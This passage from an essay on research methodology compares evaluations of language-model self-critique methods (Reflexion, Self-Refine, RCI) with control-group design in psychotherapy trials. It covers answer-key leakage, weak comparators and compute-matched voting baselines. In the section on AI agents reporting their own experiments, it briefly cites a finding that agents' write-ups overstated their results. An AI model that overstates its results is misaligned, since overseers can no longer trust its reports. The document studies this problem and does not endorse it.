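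NEMO was the only method that held up, and its inventors had the least freedom to choose the test because they had taken the design from their own earlier comparison of existing methods. This is what one would expect if freedom to choose the test were the problem, although one case proves little. The experiment covers only four methods, all from papers whose authors had published working code, so it can't show how common the pattern is.

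### Reasoning tests with and without the answer key

Much of researchers' freedom in self-critique studies lies in choosing the prompts and the rule for when to stop revising. Huang and colleagues examined both, starting with tasks on which the methods' inventors had reported clear gains. One of the methods was RCI, in which a model criticises its own answer and then improves it. Kim, Baldi and McAleer, who invented RCI, had reported gains of about 7 points on school mathematics and 15 on common-sense questions. Huang and colleagues reproduced these results with GPT-3.5, getting gains of 8.4 and 13.9 points.

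But these experiments used the answer key to decide when to stop, so the model never revised a correct answer. That rule by itself could have produced most of the gain on the common-sense questions, which each have five options. If GPT-3.5 had ignored its critiques and picked at random from the options it had not yet tried, two more attempts would have corrected half of its errors, raising its score from 75.8% to 87.9%. With critiques, it reached 89.7%.

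Huang and colleagues then repeated the test without the answer key. After two rounds of self-correction, GPT-3.5's accuracy in mathematics fell from 75.9% to 74.7%, GPT-4's from 95.5% to 89.0%, and that of Llama-2, an open model from Meta, from 62.0% to 36.5%. GPT-3.5 kept its original answer about three-quarters of the time. When it did change an answer, it was less likely to fix a wrong one than to spoil a correct one, which the answer key had prevented.

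This test was not entirely fair to self-correction either. One of the prompts included the instruction "find problems with your answer", which is sensible when the answer key has already shown that the answer is wrong, but misleading when most answers are right. Huang and colleagues also tried three wordings that were more neutral on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2. After one round of self-correction, GPT-4-Turbo answered seven fewer of 200 mathematics questions correctly with the default wording, but only one fewer with the best wording. For Llama-2, the wording that did the least harm in mathematics did the most on common-sense questions. The loss depended heavily on the prompt, but none of the wordings produced a gain.

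The other fault was a weak first prompt, as in Self-Refine's concept-coverage task, where the gain disappeared once the first prompt stated the full requirement. Huang and colleagues recommend putting as much effort into the first prompt as into the correction prompts. A weak first prompt makes the comparator weaker than it needs to be, as in the therapy trials where the favoured treatment had better-trained therapists.

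No gain from self-correction remained after these fixes, but the fixes covered only reasoning tasks and one writing task. Huang and colleagues accept that self-correction may still help with style or safety, because a model may recognise an inappropriate reply more easily than a mistake in its own reasoning.

### Fair and unfair comparisons

Kamoi and colleagues used faults like these to build a general classification of correction procedures. They call a procedure unrealistic if it uses information that nobody would have in practice, such as the answer key. They call a realistic procedure fair if the model made its best possible first attempt, using everything available to the correction step, and unfair if it did not. For example, a system that searches the web only to check its draft is unfair, because it could have searched before writing. A system that writes a program and then runs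 it to find faults is fair, because it could not have run the program before writing it.

An unfair procedure can still show whether the final answers are better than those from other methods. It can't show that the model improved on its best effort. Kamoi and colleagues found one of these problems in several well-known papers:

| Method | Problem with the comparison |
|---|---|
| RCI | The answer key decides when to stop |
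| Reflexion, on questions about Wikipedia articles | The answer key tells the agent whether it was right |
| Self-Refine | The first prompt has weak or wrong instructions or examples |
| Constitutional AI, revision stage | The first prompt does not ask for a harmless answer |

In some Self-Refine tasks, the worked examples for the first draft had the wrong labels, while the correction step had suitable instructions. Reflexion's tests on programming and games count as fair because the feedback came from running the program or playing the game.

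The objection to Constitutional AI is weaker than the others. Its developers wanted harmful drafts to revise, so prompting for harmless answers would have defeated the purpose. Comparing the drafts with the revisions is unfair only if the comparison is used as evidence that a model can improve on its best effort.

Kamoi and colleagues also provide a checklist for negative results. They recommend that researchers who report that self-correction fails use strong prompts for the correction step, and say so if they withheld tools that would be available in practice. This is useful because sceptics can have allegiances too. One of Huang's co-authors, Denny Zhou, had helped to invent self-consistency, in which a model answers a question several times and the most common answer is chosen. Huang's paper reports that self-consistency did better than a debate between several copies of a model. On the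 scale that Falkenström and colleagues used for therapy trials, self-consistency would automatically score 3 for allegiance. The result may still be right, but the team was independent only of the method it criticised.

### Inventors' results and independent results

The inventors' test and the outside test match most closely for Reflexion. Shinn and colleagues, who invented the method, and Huang's team used the same 100 questions about Wikipedia articles, and Huang's team copied the prompt.

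| Test | Answer key used | GPT-3.5 accuracy | GPT-4 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shinn and colleagues, agent can search Wikipedia | Yes | 26% → 38% | 39% → 51% |
| Shinn and colleagues, agent receives the relevant passages | Yes | 57% → 71% | 68% → 80% |
| Huang and colleagues, model answers from memory | Yes | 26% → 29% | 49% → 59% |
| Huang and colleagues, model answers from memory, two rounds | No | 26% → 25% | 49% → 43% |

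GPT-4 gained 12 points with the answer key in the inventors' tests and 10 in Huang's. Without it, GPT-4 gained nothing after one round and lost 6 points after two. The answer key seems to matter much more for GPT-4 than who ran the test.

The results for GPT-3.5 look more like an allegiance effect, since the gain with the answer key was 12 to 14 points for the inventors and only 3 for Huang's team. But the inventors' agent could search documents, which makes a reflection such as "search for the actor first" more useful. It could also keep trying until it failed three times in a row, while Huang's team stopped after two rounds of correction. With 100 questions, chance could also account for a few points either way.

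Shinn and colleagues had their own evidence that reflection needs outside information. On 50 hard programming problems, GPT-4 solved 60% at the first attempt and 68% with the full method, which includes writing and running tests. When they removed the tests and kept the reflection, it solved only 52%. Shinn and colleagues suggest that without tests the model couldn't tell whether its program was already correct, and so made harmful edits. Each result differs from the first attempt by only four problems, so the evidence is weak, but it agrees with Huang's results.

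The inventors reported other disappointing results. Reflexion lowered GPT-4's score on one set of Python problems from 80.1% to 77.1%, made no difference to a weaker model, and showed so little progress on a simulated shopping site that Shinn and colleagues stopped after four trials. Madaan and colleagues reported that Vicuna-13B, a smaller open model, could not use Self-Refine reliably. The abstracts omit these results. The Reflexion abstract gives a score of 91% on a different set of Python problems, where GPT-4 alone had scored 80%, and the Self-Refine abstract gives an average gain of about 20 points. If allegiance affected these papers, it shows most clearly in which results they emphasise, as with the therapy trial whose conclusion dwelt on the measures that favoured cognitive therapy.

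The apparent disagreement over Self-Refine arises largely because the studies tested different tasks. Self-Refine's average gain of 20 points covers seven tasks, and the largest gains came where people or GPT-4 judged which answer was better. Huang and colleagues retested the concept task but none of the tasks with the largest gains, and their mathematics experiments used prompts based on RCI's instead of Self-Refine's. Self-Refine had reported gains of only 0 to 0.2 points in mathematics, so an independent result slightly below zero hardly contradicts it.

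Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, tested both Self-Refine and Reflexion and found that neither reliably beat repeated sampling at equal cost, but this comparison is even further from the original ones. Mirzaei used models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, only mathematics questions, and a tougher comparator than a single answer. Since both groups of inventors had already reported that their methods failed with a weaker model, a poor result with small models does not show that they exaggerated. (Model size is only a rough guide to ability, and recent small models can be better than older, larger ones.)

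Measuring the effect of allegiance would require two teams that differ in their stake in the method and in little else. In these comparisons, the team changed along with the model, the task, the prompts, the number of attempts or the comparator, and sometimes several of these at once. Allegiance could often explain the direction of the difference, but so could the known faults in the original designs. These studies therefore don't measure the size of allegiance's effect in self-critique research. The gap of about 30 percentage points that Buchka and colleagues found can't be used as an estimate, because it measures how often the newer method won, not by how much. The correlations from therapy research can't be used either, because they describe different outcomes.

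### AI agents that report on their own experiments

AI agents can now run experiments and write up the results, so they assess their own work, like researchers who test their own methods. The research group Epoch AI reported in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) that agents' write-ups overstated their results. This isn't quite allegiance as psychotherapy researchers use the term, because an agent has no career to advance. A simpler explanation may be that models learn what a paper looks like from published research, and in the papers that Norel and colleagues surveyed, researchers always presented their own method as one of the best.

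Researchers who test their own AI methods need someone else to check the work. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes one way of doing so. Researchers gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished conference papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without human help but could not make substantial progress on the questions. The people who wrote the original papers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

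One of the agents' failings was poor judgement about what makes research good enough to publish, a serious handicap for anyone assessing their own experiments. Each reviewer had written a competing paper on the same question, so they were unusually well placed to notice what the agents had missed but also had a reason to prefer their own approach. A second model working in a different software setup failed in the same ways, so the result probably doesn't depend on one particular agent. It could still depend on the choice of reviewers, but the reviews and the agents' work are public, so outsiders can check the reviewers' judgement.

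## What counts as a placebo in psychotherapy and in AI

A trial can only show that a treatment did better than its comparator. In some of the AI studies described so far, the comparator was too weak, for example because the first prompt left out part of the task. Psychotherapy researchers have measured how much the choice of comparator affects results, and they have argued for decades about which comparators count as placebos.

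### Waiting lists and usual care

The easiest comparator to arrange is a waiting list, where patients receive the therapy after the trial ends. *Methods for pragmatic randomized clinical trials of pain therapies* explains that this controls for the natural course of the illness and for regression to the mean. People tend to join a trial when they feel unusually bad, so many would feel better a few months later anyway. A waiting list doesn't control for placebo effects, because the patients have no treatment to believe in yet. Patients in a no-treatment group know that the trial will never treat them. Patients in a usual-care group get whatever care they would ordinarily receive, so comparing the therapy with usual care shows whether it improves on existing practice.

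*The overestimation of the effect sizes of psychotherapies for depression* (Cuijpers, Miguel and colleagues, 2024) compared waiting lists with usual care as control conditions across 333 trials with 41,480 participants. Therapy had an average effect of 0.95 standard deviations in trials with a waiting list and 0.63 in trials with usual care. The two sets of trials differed in other ways, such as how they recruited patients, but adjusting for these differences did not remove the gap.

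The gap seems to come from the control groups. Patients on waiting lists improved by 0.37 standard deviations and patients in usual care by 0.64, while there was little sign that therapy worked better in one set of trials than in the other. In an earlier analysis, Cuijpers's group estimated the difference between the two control conditions at 0.29, about as large as the advantage of antidepressants over placebo pills.

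Patients on waiting lists get better on average. To find out whether waiting holds them back, researchers need to compare them with people who get nothing and expect nothing. *Waiting list may be a nocebo condition in psychotherapy trials* (2014) made this comparison using 49 trials of CBT for depression. (A nocebo is the harmful counterpart of a placebo.) It used network meta-analysis, which can compare two conditions through a third. For example, researchers can combine trials that compare CBT with a waiting list and trials that compare it with no treatment to estimate the difference between waiting and no treatment. The odds of responding were 2.9 times as high with no treatment as on a waiting list. If 20 of every 100 waiting patients responded, about 42 of every 100 untreated patients would.

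That difference did not hold after attempts to adjust for publication bias. Michopoulos, Furukawa and colleagues (2021) later analysed 123 trials in *Different control conditions can produce different effect estimates in psychotherapy trials* and got a smaller odds ratio of 1.93 (95% interval 1.30 to 2.86), or about 33 untreated patients in the same example. *Exploring the Moderating Effect of Control Group Type on Intervention Effectiveness* reports a similar pattern in school programmes to prevent anxiety. In programmes for selected pupils, those offered nothing did 0.37 standard deviations better than those on a waiting list, but in programmes for all pupils, the type of control group made no clear difference.

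One suggested explanation is that people promised treatment put off trying to change. This would fit the school results if most pupils in the general programmes had no problem to work on. But the trials that used a waiting list were not chosen at random, so other differences between the trials may explain part of the effect. There is strong evidence that waiting lists exaggerate the benefits of therapy, but weaker evidence that they harm patients.

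### Placebo therapies

A placebo therapy should include everything in the real therapy except the ingredients that are supposed to cause improvement, according to the theory behind it. Locher and colleagues argue that researchers therefore have to tailor the placebo to the treatment they are testing. Patients in the placebo group often talk to a sympathetic therapist who avoids the therapy's special techniques. Researchers call this an attention control or, if it is closer to ordinary counselling, supportive therapy. If the full therapy does better and everything else was equal, its techniques probably matter.

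Control groups in psychotherapy trials often received fewer sessions than treatment groups. *Comparing apples and oranges in youth depression treatments?* found that treatment groups in trials with young people had an average of 12.9 sessions and control groups had 5.7. Excluding trials with waiting lists did not remove the difference.

In 2003, Baskin and colleagues examined whether such inequalities affect the results. They called a placebo therapy structurally equivalent if it matched the real one in the number and length of sessions, the format, the therapists' training, whether therapists adapted the treatment to each patient, and whether patients could discuss topics relevant to the treatment. Real therapies had a negligible advantage over structurally equivalent placebos and a larger one over the others, according to Watkins and Newbold's (2020) account in *Factorial Designs Help to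 Understand How Psychological Therapy Works*.

This evidence against special techniques may be weaker than it looks. Watkins and Newbold point out that it is hard to give a placebo an equally convincing rationale without turning it into a genuine treatment. Matching the placebo closely to the treatment removes unfair advantages, but it may also give the placebo the ingredient it was supposed to lack.

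Many placebo therapies probably have the opposite fault. In the analysis by Michopoulos and colleagues, the odds of responding were 2.03 times as high with a psychological placebo as on a waiting list. The figure for no treatment was 1.93, so the placebos hardly did better than nothing. Placebo pills did somewhat better, at 2.66, but the intervals around all three figures are wide.

Supportive therapy appears to do much more. *Time-Dependent Changes in Depressive Symptoms Among Control Participants* describes an earlier meta-analysis by Cuijpers and colleagues, who attributed nearly a third of the improvement in depression to spontaneous remission and nearly half to non-specific factors. If these effects add up, about a fifth is left for specific techniques. The difference is probably because supportive therapy is a fuller treatment than many of the conversations used as placebos in trials.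 Both are called "controls", which makes results from different trials hard to compare.

### Rival therapies

A patient choosing between two established therapies needs to know how they compare. For a fair comparison, both must be "bona fide", a term Leichsenring and colleagues use for a therapy that trained therapists deliver, that practitioners could adopt from a manual or book, and that has components based on a theory of change. Such a trial doesn't show which component made one therapy more effective, or whether either is better than nothing when the two perform equally well.

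A trial can follow its protocol exactly and still treat one therapy unfairly. Leichsenring and colleagues cite a 2010 trial in which Gilboa-Schechtman and colleagues compared CBT with psychodynamic therapy for adolescents with PTSD. The CBT therapists had five days of training from a world expert, while the psychodynamic therapists had two days from one of the trial's authors, whose expertise in that therapy was unclear. The protocol also told the psychodynamic therapists not to address the trauma directly, although existing psychodynamic treatments for PTSD focus on it.

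Humanistic therapies, which rely on an empathic relationship between therapist and client, are often the comparator for CBT. Schünemann and colleagues found that only about half of the humanistic treatments in their 50 studies were bona fide. As expected, the others did worse on symptoms, by 0.12 standard deviations at the end of treatment and 0.16 at follow-up, but neither difference was statistically significant. Whether a treatment was bona fide significantly predicted only one of five outcomes. This measure of quality was also crude, since a treatment could qualify by having trained therapists and citing an established manual. The poor quality of many humanistic comparators is well documented, but its effect on the results is uncertain.

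Comparisons between bona fide therapies have mostly found small differences or none. Researchers call this the Dodo bird verdict, after the character in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* who declares that everybody has won. Sanders (2026), in *The Dodo Bird, The Archbishop, and The Squirrel*, describes it as still controversial. Even if it is correct, two therapies can produce equal results through different mechanisms, as DeRubeis, Brotman and Gibbons point out in *A Conceptual and Methodological Analysis of the Nonspecifics Argument*.

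### Removing one component

A dismantling study compares a full therapy with a version that lacks one component. The best-known example is *A component analysis of cognitive-behavioral treatment for depression* (Jacobson, Dobson and colleagues, 1996). They randomly assigned 150 outpatients to three versions of cognitive therapy:

- behavioural activation alone, which gets patients to plan and take up activities
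- behavioural activation plus training in how to question automatic thoughts, the negative interpretations that come to mind unprompted
- the full therapy, which adds work on core schemas, the deeper beliefs behind those thoughts

The groups did not differ significantly, and some observers concluded that behavioural activation is sufficient on its own. According to the theory behind cognitive therapy, patients recover because their thoughts and beliefs change, so the full version should have done best.

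Watkins and Newbold explain that this conclusion doesn't follow, because every group received behavioural activation and so the trial could not measure its effect. The trial also tested work on automatic thoughts only as an addition to behavioural activation, and such work might help patients who haven't had behavioural activation.

They recommend a factorial design, which would test all eight combinations of the three components. Let $\bar{y}_{bts}$ be the average improvement in a group, where $b$, $t$ and $s$ are 1 if the group received behavioural activation, work on automatic thoughts and work on schemas, and 0 if it did not. The main effect of behavioural activation is the average difference it makes across the four combinations of the other two components:

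$$\frac{1}{4}\sum_{t,s}\left(\bar{y}_{1ts}-\bar{y}_{0ts}\right)$$

Jacobson's trial had only $\bar{y}_{100}$, $\bar{y}_{110}$ and $\bar{y}_{111}$, so every term with $b=0$ is missing. A factorial trial also uses its patients efficiently, because they all contribute to the estimate for each component. Watkins and Newbold describe a trial that tested seven components of online CBT at once in 767 depressed adults. It used 32 of the 128 possible combinations, which is enough if complicated interactions between components are negligible.

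The trials were also too small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $d$ standard deviations at the usual 5% threshold, a trial needs about $16/d^2$ patients per group. Bell, Marcus and Goodlad (2013), in *Are the Parts as Good as the Whole?*, suggest 0.24 as a plausible effect for one component, which is half the average advantage of therapy over a placebo. Detecting it would take about 275 patients per group. Jacobson's trial had 50 per group, enough to detect a difference of about 0.56. Component studies averaged 23, which gives about a one in eight chance of detecting an effect of 0.24.

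Meta-analysis can partly make up for small samples. In the first meta-analysis of component studies, *Where oh where are the specific ingredients?* (2001), Ahn and Wampold found no significant advantage for the fuller treatments across 27 comparisons and concluded that common factors, not special techniques, make therapy work. Bell and colleagues later collected 66 component studies and separated those that removed a component from those that added one.

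| Type of study | Advantage of the fuller treatment at the end of therapy (95% interval) | Advantage at follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a component | 0.01 (−0.11 to 0.12) | 0.08, not significant |
| Adding a component | 0.14 (0.03 to 0.24) | 0.28, significant |

The interval for removing a component excludes an average effect of 0.24, so small samples can explain why individual studies found no effect, but not why the 30 studies found none when pooled. A few components could still matter despite the average. Ten of the studies concerned EMDR, a trauma therapy that includes side-to-side eye movements, and many of these seem to have been attempts to show that the eye movements are useless. However, the other 20 studies also averaged 0.01.

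Researchers usually add a component because they expect it to help, and remove one because they suspect it is unnecessary, so allegiance may explain some of the contrast between the two rows. Bell and colleagues also reject Ahn and Wampold's conclusion because the shorter treatment in a component study still contains special techniques. Equal results therefore can't show that common factors account for the whole benefit. Similarly, if chemotherapy plus radiation worked no better than either alone, nobody would conclude that cancer treatment works through common factors.

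### Grünbaum's definition and the common-factors reply

In the 1980s, the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum proposed a definition of placebo that depends on a theory of the treatment. He called the ingredients that should help according to the theory "characteristic" and the rest "incidental". A treatment is a placebo for a disorder if none of its characteristic ingredients helps with that disorder. Such a placebo can still work through its incidental ingredients, and a therapist can give one while sincerely believing the theory.

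The same ingredient can be incidental in one theory and characteristic in another. Empathic listening is incidental in cognitive therapy, but humanistic therapists consider it central. A trial of cognitive therapy that uses supportive listening as its placebo therefore gives the control group something close to the active ingredient of a rival therapy.

Common-factors theorists such as Wampold object to subtracting these ingredients from a therapy's measured effect. They argue that attention, hope and a convincing explanation of the patient's problem are part of how therapy works, so a trial that gives both groups all of these leaves out much of what the therapy does. Locher and colleagues cite a 2016 paper, co-written by Wampold, that proposed no treatment or usual care as the right comparator for establishing whether a therapy works, and reply that such comparators exaggerate the benefit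 and can't show which components are responsible.

The disagreement is partly about which question to ask. A health service deciding whether to offer a therapy needs to know how much it improves on existing care in total, including the effect of attention. Someone deciding what to teach therapists needs to know where the effect comes from. How much special techniques contribute is still disputed. DeRubeis and colleagues argue that, for each of four disorders, at least one therapy works through theory-driven means, while Watkins and Newbold cite a review that found the evidence insufficient to settle the matter.

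A treatment can help patients even if it does no better than a placebo. Locher and colleagues describe a trial in which Kim and colleagues taught some patients with panic disorder to breathe in a way that raises carbon dioxide in the body, and others to breathe in a way that lowers it. Both groups benefited, neither more than the other, and the researchers attributed the benefit to what the two treatments had in common. The result counts against any theory on which the direction of the change matters, but it is not a reason to tell patients that breathing training doesn't help.

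The same goes for critique-and-revise. Suppose a model scores 70% on its first drafts, 80% after real critiques and 80% after placebo critiques. The theory that the model improves because of the critiques' content would be wrong, at least for those questions. But the procedure would still add 10 percentage points, which would be a reason to use it if there were no easier way to get them.

Similar scores for a method and its placebo suggest that the ingredient being tested adds little only if two conditions hold. First, the scores must match within a narrow margin, because a small test can fail to find a significant difference even when a real one exists. Second, the placebo must lack the ingredient, or the scores may match only because both versions contain it.

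### AI counterparts of the control groups

Most of the controls in therapy trials have a reasonably close counterpart in tests of critique-and-revise.

| Control in a therapy trial | AI counterpart | What the comparison leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting list or no treatment | The first draft, without revision | Whether any second attempt would have helped |
| Usual care | The best prompt and settings people already use | Why the new method does better |
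| Attention placebo | A placebo critique, then a normal revision | Whether real critiques differ in length or tone |
| Structurally matched placebo | A placebo critique of the same length, format and tone that also gives the same verdict on the draft | Whether the verdict itself helps |
| Bona fide rival | Re-solving or repeated sampling on a matched budget, with equally careful prompts | Which ingredient makes the difference |
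| Dismantling study | The full cycle without one element, such as the suggested correction | What that element would do on its own |
| Factorial trial | Every combination of the elements | Whether the result holds for other models |

For methods that train a model on AI feedback, the nearest thing to a no-treatment group is a frozen control.

As Grünbaum's definition implies, the right placebo critique depends on the theory under test. In the train example, the real critique was that four hours after 9:40 is 13:40, which is later than the arrival time. A critique borrowed from another timetable question would contain no information about this journey, so it is a suitable placebo if the theory is that critiques work by locating the error. But it would still show how to count forward from the departure time, which is the active ingredient if the theory is that critiques teach a way of checking.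 Similarly, the bare instruction "check your answer" is a control for the theory that specific feedback helps, but it can't be a control for the theory that models improve when asked to look again, because there it is the treatment.

Kim's breathing experiment also suggests a test in which some drafts receive the real critique and others receive one that recommends the opposite. But a reversed critique isn't neutral, because it may lead the model to abandon a correct answer. The real critique would then look helpful only because it did no damage.

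Unlike a patient on a waiting list, an unrevised draft does not change over time. Regression to the mean can still occur if researchers choose questions based on the model's earlier results. For example, if a model has a 50% chance of solving each question in a set, and researchers keep only the questions it has just failed, it will solve about half of them on a second attempt without any feedback.

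A comparator can also make a model perform worse than it otherwise would, just as being on a waiting list may make patients improve less. A model asked for "a first draft" and told about a later revision might leave work for that revision. Researchers could check this by asking the same questions with and without mentioning revision.

### Where the analogy holds and where it fails

AI researchers can match conditions far more closely than therapy researchers, because they can reset a model and change only the critique. Locher and colleagues hope that virtual therapists will one day make psychotherapy easier to study by giving every patient the same amount of empathy and encouragement, a degree of control that AI researchers already have.

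Sample size is also less of an obstacle. Suppose critiques raise accuracy from 80% to 82%. Detecting this would take about 6,000 questions per condition if each condition used different questions. If both conditions used the same questions, and critiques corrected 4% of the answers and made 2% wrong that had been right, about 1,200 questions would be enough.

Using the same model in every condition is equivalent to a crossed-therapist design, where the same therapists deliver both treatments. Falkenström and colleagues warn of contamination in this design, because therapists may carry techniques from one treatment into the other. Resetting the model prevents this, but the model can still use the technique under test without being told to. Models trained for reasoning often check and correct their work before they answer, so a condition without a critique step may still contain self-critique.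 This makes the benefit of the added step look smaller, much as good usual care does in a therapy trial.

A crossed design also doesn't guarantee equal skill in both treatments, as Cottraux's trial of cognitive and supportive therapy illustrates. Similarly, developers may have trained a model on many examples of revising an answer in response to feedback and few examples of choosing among several fresh attempts. The model would then be better prepared for the feedback condition, although its weights are the same in both.

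A thousand runs of one model give a precise estimate for that model but reveal little about others, just as a thousand sessions with one therapist reveal little about other therapists. Falkenström and colleagues recommend that crossed trials test whether the difference between treatments varies from therapist to therapist. AI researchers would need several models to run the equivalent test. Results can differ between models, as when Self-Refine helped GPT-4 on some tasks but did not work reliably with Vicuna-13B.

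The analogy is weakest for patients' expectations. Patients may improve because they expect a treatment to help, but nobody has established an equivalent in language models. A critique implies that something is wrong with the draft, which may lead the model to change its answer regardless of the critique's content. But the model is then responding to a suggestion in the prompt, and the change can just as easily make the answer worse.

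An experiment by Tondorf and colleagues, which Locher and colleagues describe, could be adapted to study such responses. Two groups of healthy volunteers did the same online writing exercise, but only one group heard that it would improve their mood in the long run. Only that group had a lasting decrease in negative feelings. In the AI version, the model would receive the same critique twice from the same starting point, once with a note that it came from an expert and once without. Any difference in the revisions would be due to the note. It would show that the model is sensitive to how a critique is presented, but not that the model expects to improve.

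## Gains that come from extra computation

Three rounds of critique and revision take seven model calls, one for the first draft and two for each round, so the extra computation may explain some or all of any improvement. A fairer test compares the result with that of a method that also makes seven calls but involves no critique. The usual choice is self-consistency, which here means a majority vote among seven separately generated answers.

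Comparing critique with self-consistency is like comparing two bona fide treatments in a therapy trial. It can show whether critique is a good use of the computation, but not whether the content of the critiques has any effect, because critique could help and still do worse than self-consistency.

### Matching the budget

Counting calls matches budgets only roughly, because a critique is usually shorter than a full solution. Most studies count tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. If a solution takes 300 tokens and a critique takes 150, an initial solution and three rounds of critique and revision produce 300 + 3 × (150 + 300) = 1,650 tokens. That is as many as five and a half fresh attempts would produce, whereas counting calls would allow seven.

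Mirzaei plots the accuracy of voting against computation and reads the curve at the amount of computation the method uses, because that amount may not match a whole number of answers (it could equal 5.5, for example). To build the curve, Mirzaei has the model answer each question 16 times, then draws random groups from those answers to estimate how accurate a vote among any smaller number would be, without running the model again.

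As a smaller example, suppose the pool for the train question holds five answers. Three are the correct 3 hours 25 minutes, and two are 4 hours 25 minutes. A single answer drawn at random is right 60% of the time. Seven of the ten groups of three have a correct majority, so a vote among three is right 70% of the time, and a vote among all five is always right. If only two of the five answers were correct, these figures would be 40%, 30% and 0%. Voting favors the more common answer, so it helps overall only if that answer is usually right.

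Averaging over all the questions gives the curve. Suppose it reaches 77% for four answers (1,200 tokens) and 79% for six (1,800 tokens). A straight line between those points gives 78.5% at 1,650 tokens. If the critique method uses 1,650 tokens and scores 76%, it beats a single answer that scores 70% by 6 points, but falls 2.5 points behind repeated answers with equal tokens. The real curve tends to bend above the straight line, so using the line slightly favours the critique method.

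A simpler approach gives every method the same token limit, but methods use different shares of it. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) allowed each method up to 960 generated tokens per question. In debates between two copies of a model, the rebuttals used about 85% of their allowance and the closing statements about 15%, so the paper calls its limit a ceiling rather than a budget.

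### Seven methods at equal cost

Mirzaei tested seven methods on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, using 150 questions from each of two benchmarks, one of school mathematics and one of competition mathematics. The methods were:

- a single step-by-step answer
- a single answer that begins with a plan
- Self-Refine, with three rounds of critique
- Reflexion, which retries only if the model judges its own answer wrong
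- "forced" Reflexion, Mirzaei's variant, which always retries
- best-of-eight, in which the model writes eight solutions and then picks one
- a debate between three copies of the model

No method had access to the correct answers. The largest model ran only four of the seven methods, which left 36 comparisons in all.

No method reliably beat voting at equal cost, and ten of the comparisons were reliably worse. Only two of the ten remain significant after a correction for all 36 tests at once. The overall pattern is more convincing. Self-Refine, forced Reflexion and best-of-eight all make the model inspect its own output, and all 18 of their comparisons came out negative. Mirzaei grouped these three methods after seeing the results, but a grouping chosen in advance, with debate in place of best-of-eight, was also negative in all 16 of its comparisons. (The comparisons share questions and pools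 of answers, so they are not 16 or 18 independent pieces of evidence.)

| Model size and benchmark | Single answer | Self-Refine | Voting at the same cost | Forced Reflexion | Voting at the same cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, school | 72.0% | 72.0% | 78.3% | 71.3% | 76.3% |
| 1.5B, competition | 47.3% | 47.3% | 53.6% | 43.3% | 52.3% |
| 3B, school | 83.3% | 83.3% | 88.1% | 83.3% | 88.6% |
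| 3B, competition | 61.3% | 58.7% | 63.7% | 60.7% | 64.9% |
| 7B, school | 88.7% | 88.7% | 92.3% | 87.3% | 92.9% |
| 7B, competition | 66.7% | 66.7% | 73.0% | 63.3% | 73.5% |

With the largest model, Self-Refine and forced Reflexion trailed voting by between 3.6 and 10.1 points. But Self-Refine scored exactly the same as a single answer in five of the six settings. Either the model kept its original answers, or its corrections and new mistakes cancelled out. Critique therefore produced no gain in this experiment that extra computation could explain. The deficit relative to voting is what the model would have gained by using the same tokens for more attempts.

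The experiment could typically detect only differences of at least five or six points, so it doesn't exclude smaller benefits. A limit of 1,024 tokens per call also cut off some long solutions to competition problems, which Mirzaei scored as wrong. This puts methods that give a single final answer at a disadvantage, because voting can still produce the right answer when a few solutions are unfinished. When Mirzaei kept only the 109 competition problems for which the 7B model had finished every answer, Self-Refine's deficit shrank from 6.3 points to 4.5 and was no longer significant. Best-of-eight went from 2.4 points behind voting to 2.7 points ahead, which was significant. These were the easier problems, so this analysis isn't clearly better than the main one, but it weakens the claim that nothing beats voting.

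On the smallest model, the ordinary version of Reflexion scored 3.9 and 1.7 points above voting with equal computation, although neither difference was significant. But the model judged its first answer correct on all 300 questions, so it never reflected or retried, and Mirzaei was in effect testing a single answer. A therapy trial would have the same problem if the therapists never delivered the therapy, and only a check on what they did would reveal it. The 3B model did retry, on 23% of the school questions and 69% of the competition questions. A different wording of "Is your final answer correct?" might also have produced more retries.

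### Choosing an answer or counting answers

Best-of-eight allows a cleaner comparison, because the same eight solutions can also be put to a vote. Only the final step then differs, since the model, the solutions and the tokens used to generate them are the same. Voting beat choosing one solution by 8.0 and 11.3 points with the 1.5B model and by 5.3 and 17.3 points with the 3B model. With the 7B model, the gaps were 2.0 and 1.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

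The gap shrank because the larger model agreed with the majority more often. It was still usually wrong when it disagreed. The 7B model overruled the majority on 8 school questions and 24 competition questions. When exactly one of the two was right, it was the model only 20% and 33% of the time, respectively, though these percentages are based on very few questions. The smallest model also picked the first solution in the list about three-quarters of the time, so position bias was part of its problem.

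Mirzaei's first analysis mistakenly scored best-of-eight by its vote instead of by the model's choice, which put the method slightly ahead of the baseline. The error was found only because two figures that should have differed were identical. Mirzaei has published all the generated answers, so others can check the corrected scores.

Models trained as judges don't solve the problem either. In *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested ten of them, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. None reliably outperformed a majority vote on mathematics, although two of the largest did when choosing among answers from weaker models.

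### Earlier tests of reasoning and code repair

Two earlier studies had made the case for equal budgets. Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning in Token Economies*, allowed each method up to 20 calls or 10,000 tokens per question and found that self-consistency usually matched or beat debate, Reflexion and several other methods. Tree of Thoughts, which searches through partial solutions, was an exception. With GPT-4 it did far better than self-consistency on a number puzzle, but with GPT-3.5 it did far worse. Mirzaei points out that the study used only 100 questions per benchmark and reported no confidence intervals.

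In programming, a vote is unnecessary if tests can show which program works. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) compared repairing failed programs with writing new ones, using the same tests for both. When GPT-4 wrote ten programs and made one repair to each, its success rate was 1.05 times that of 20 fresh programs. When it wrote two programs and made ten repairs to each, the rate was 0.97 times that of 22 fresh programs. Varied starting programs seem to have mattered more than repeated repairs to any one of them. Repair did relatively better on hard problems, where a fresh attempt was less likely to succeed.

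Olausson and colleagues also replaced GPT-4's explanations of its errors with explanations from human programmers, and the share of repairs that passed the tests rose from 33.3% to 52.6%. This large difference is good evidence that the content of a critique has a specific effect. GPT-4's own critiques were apparently not good enough to make repair much better than starting again.

### Debate as majority voting

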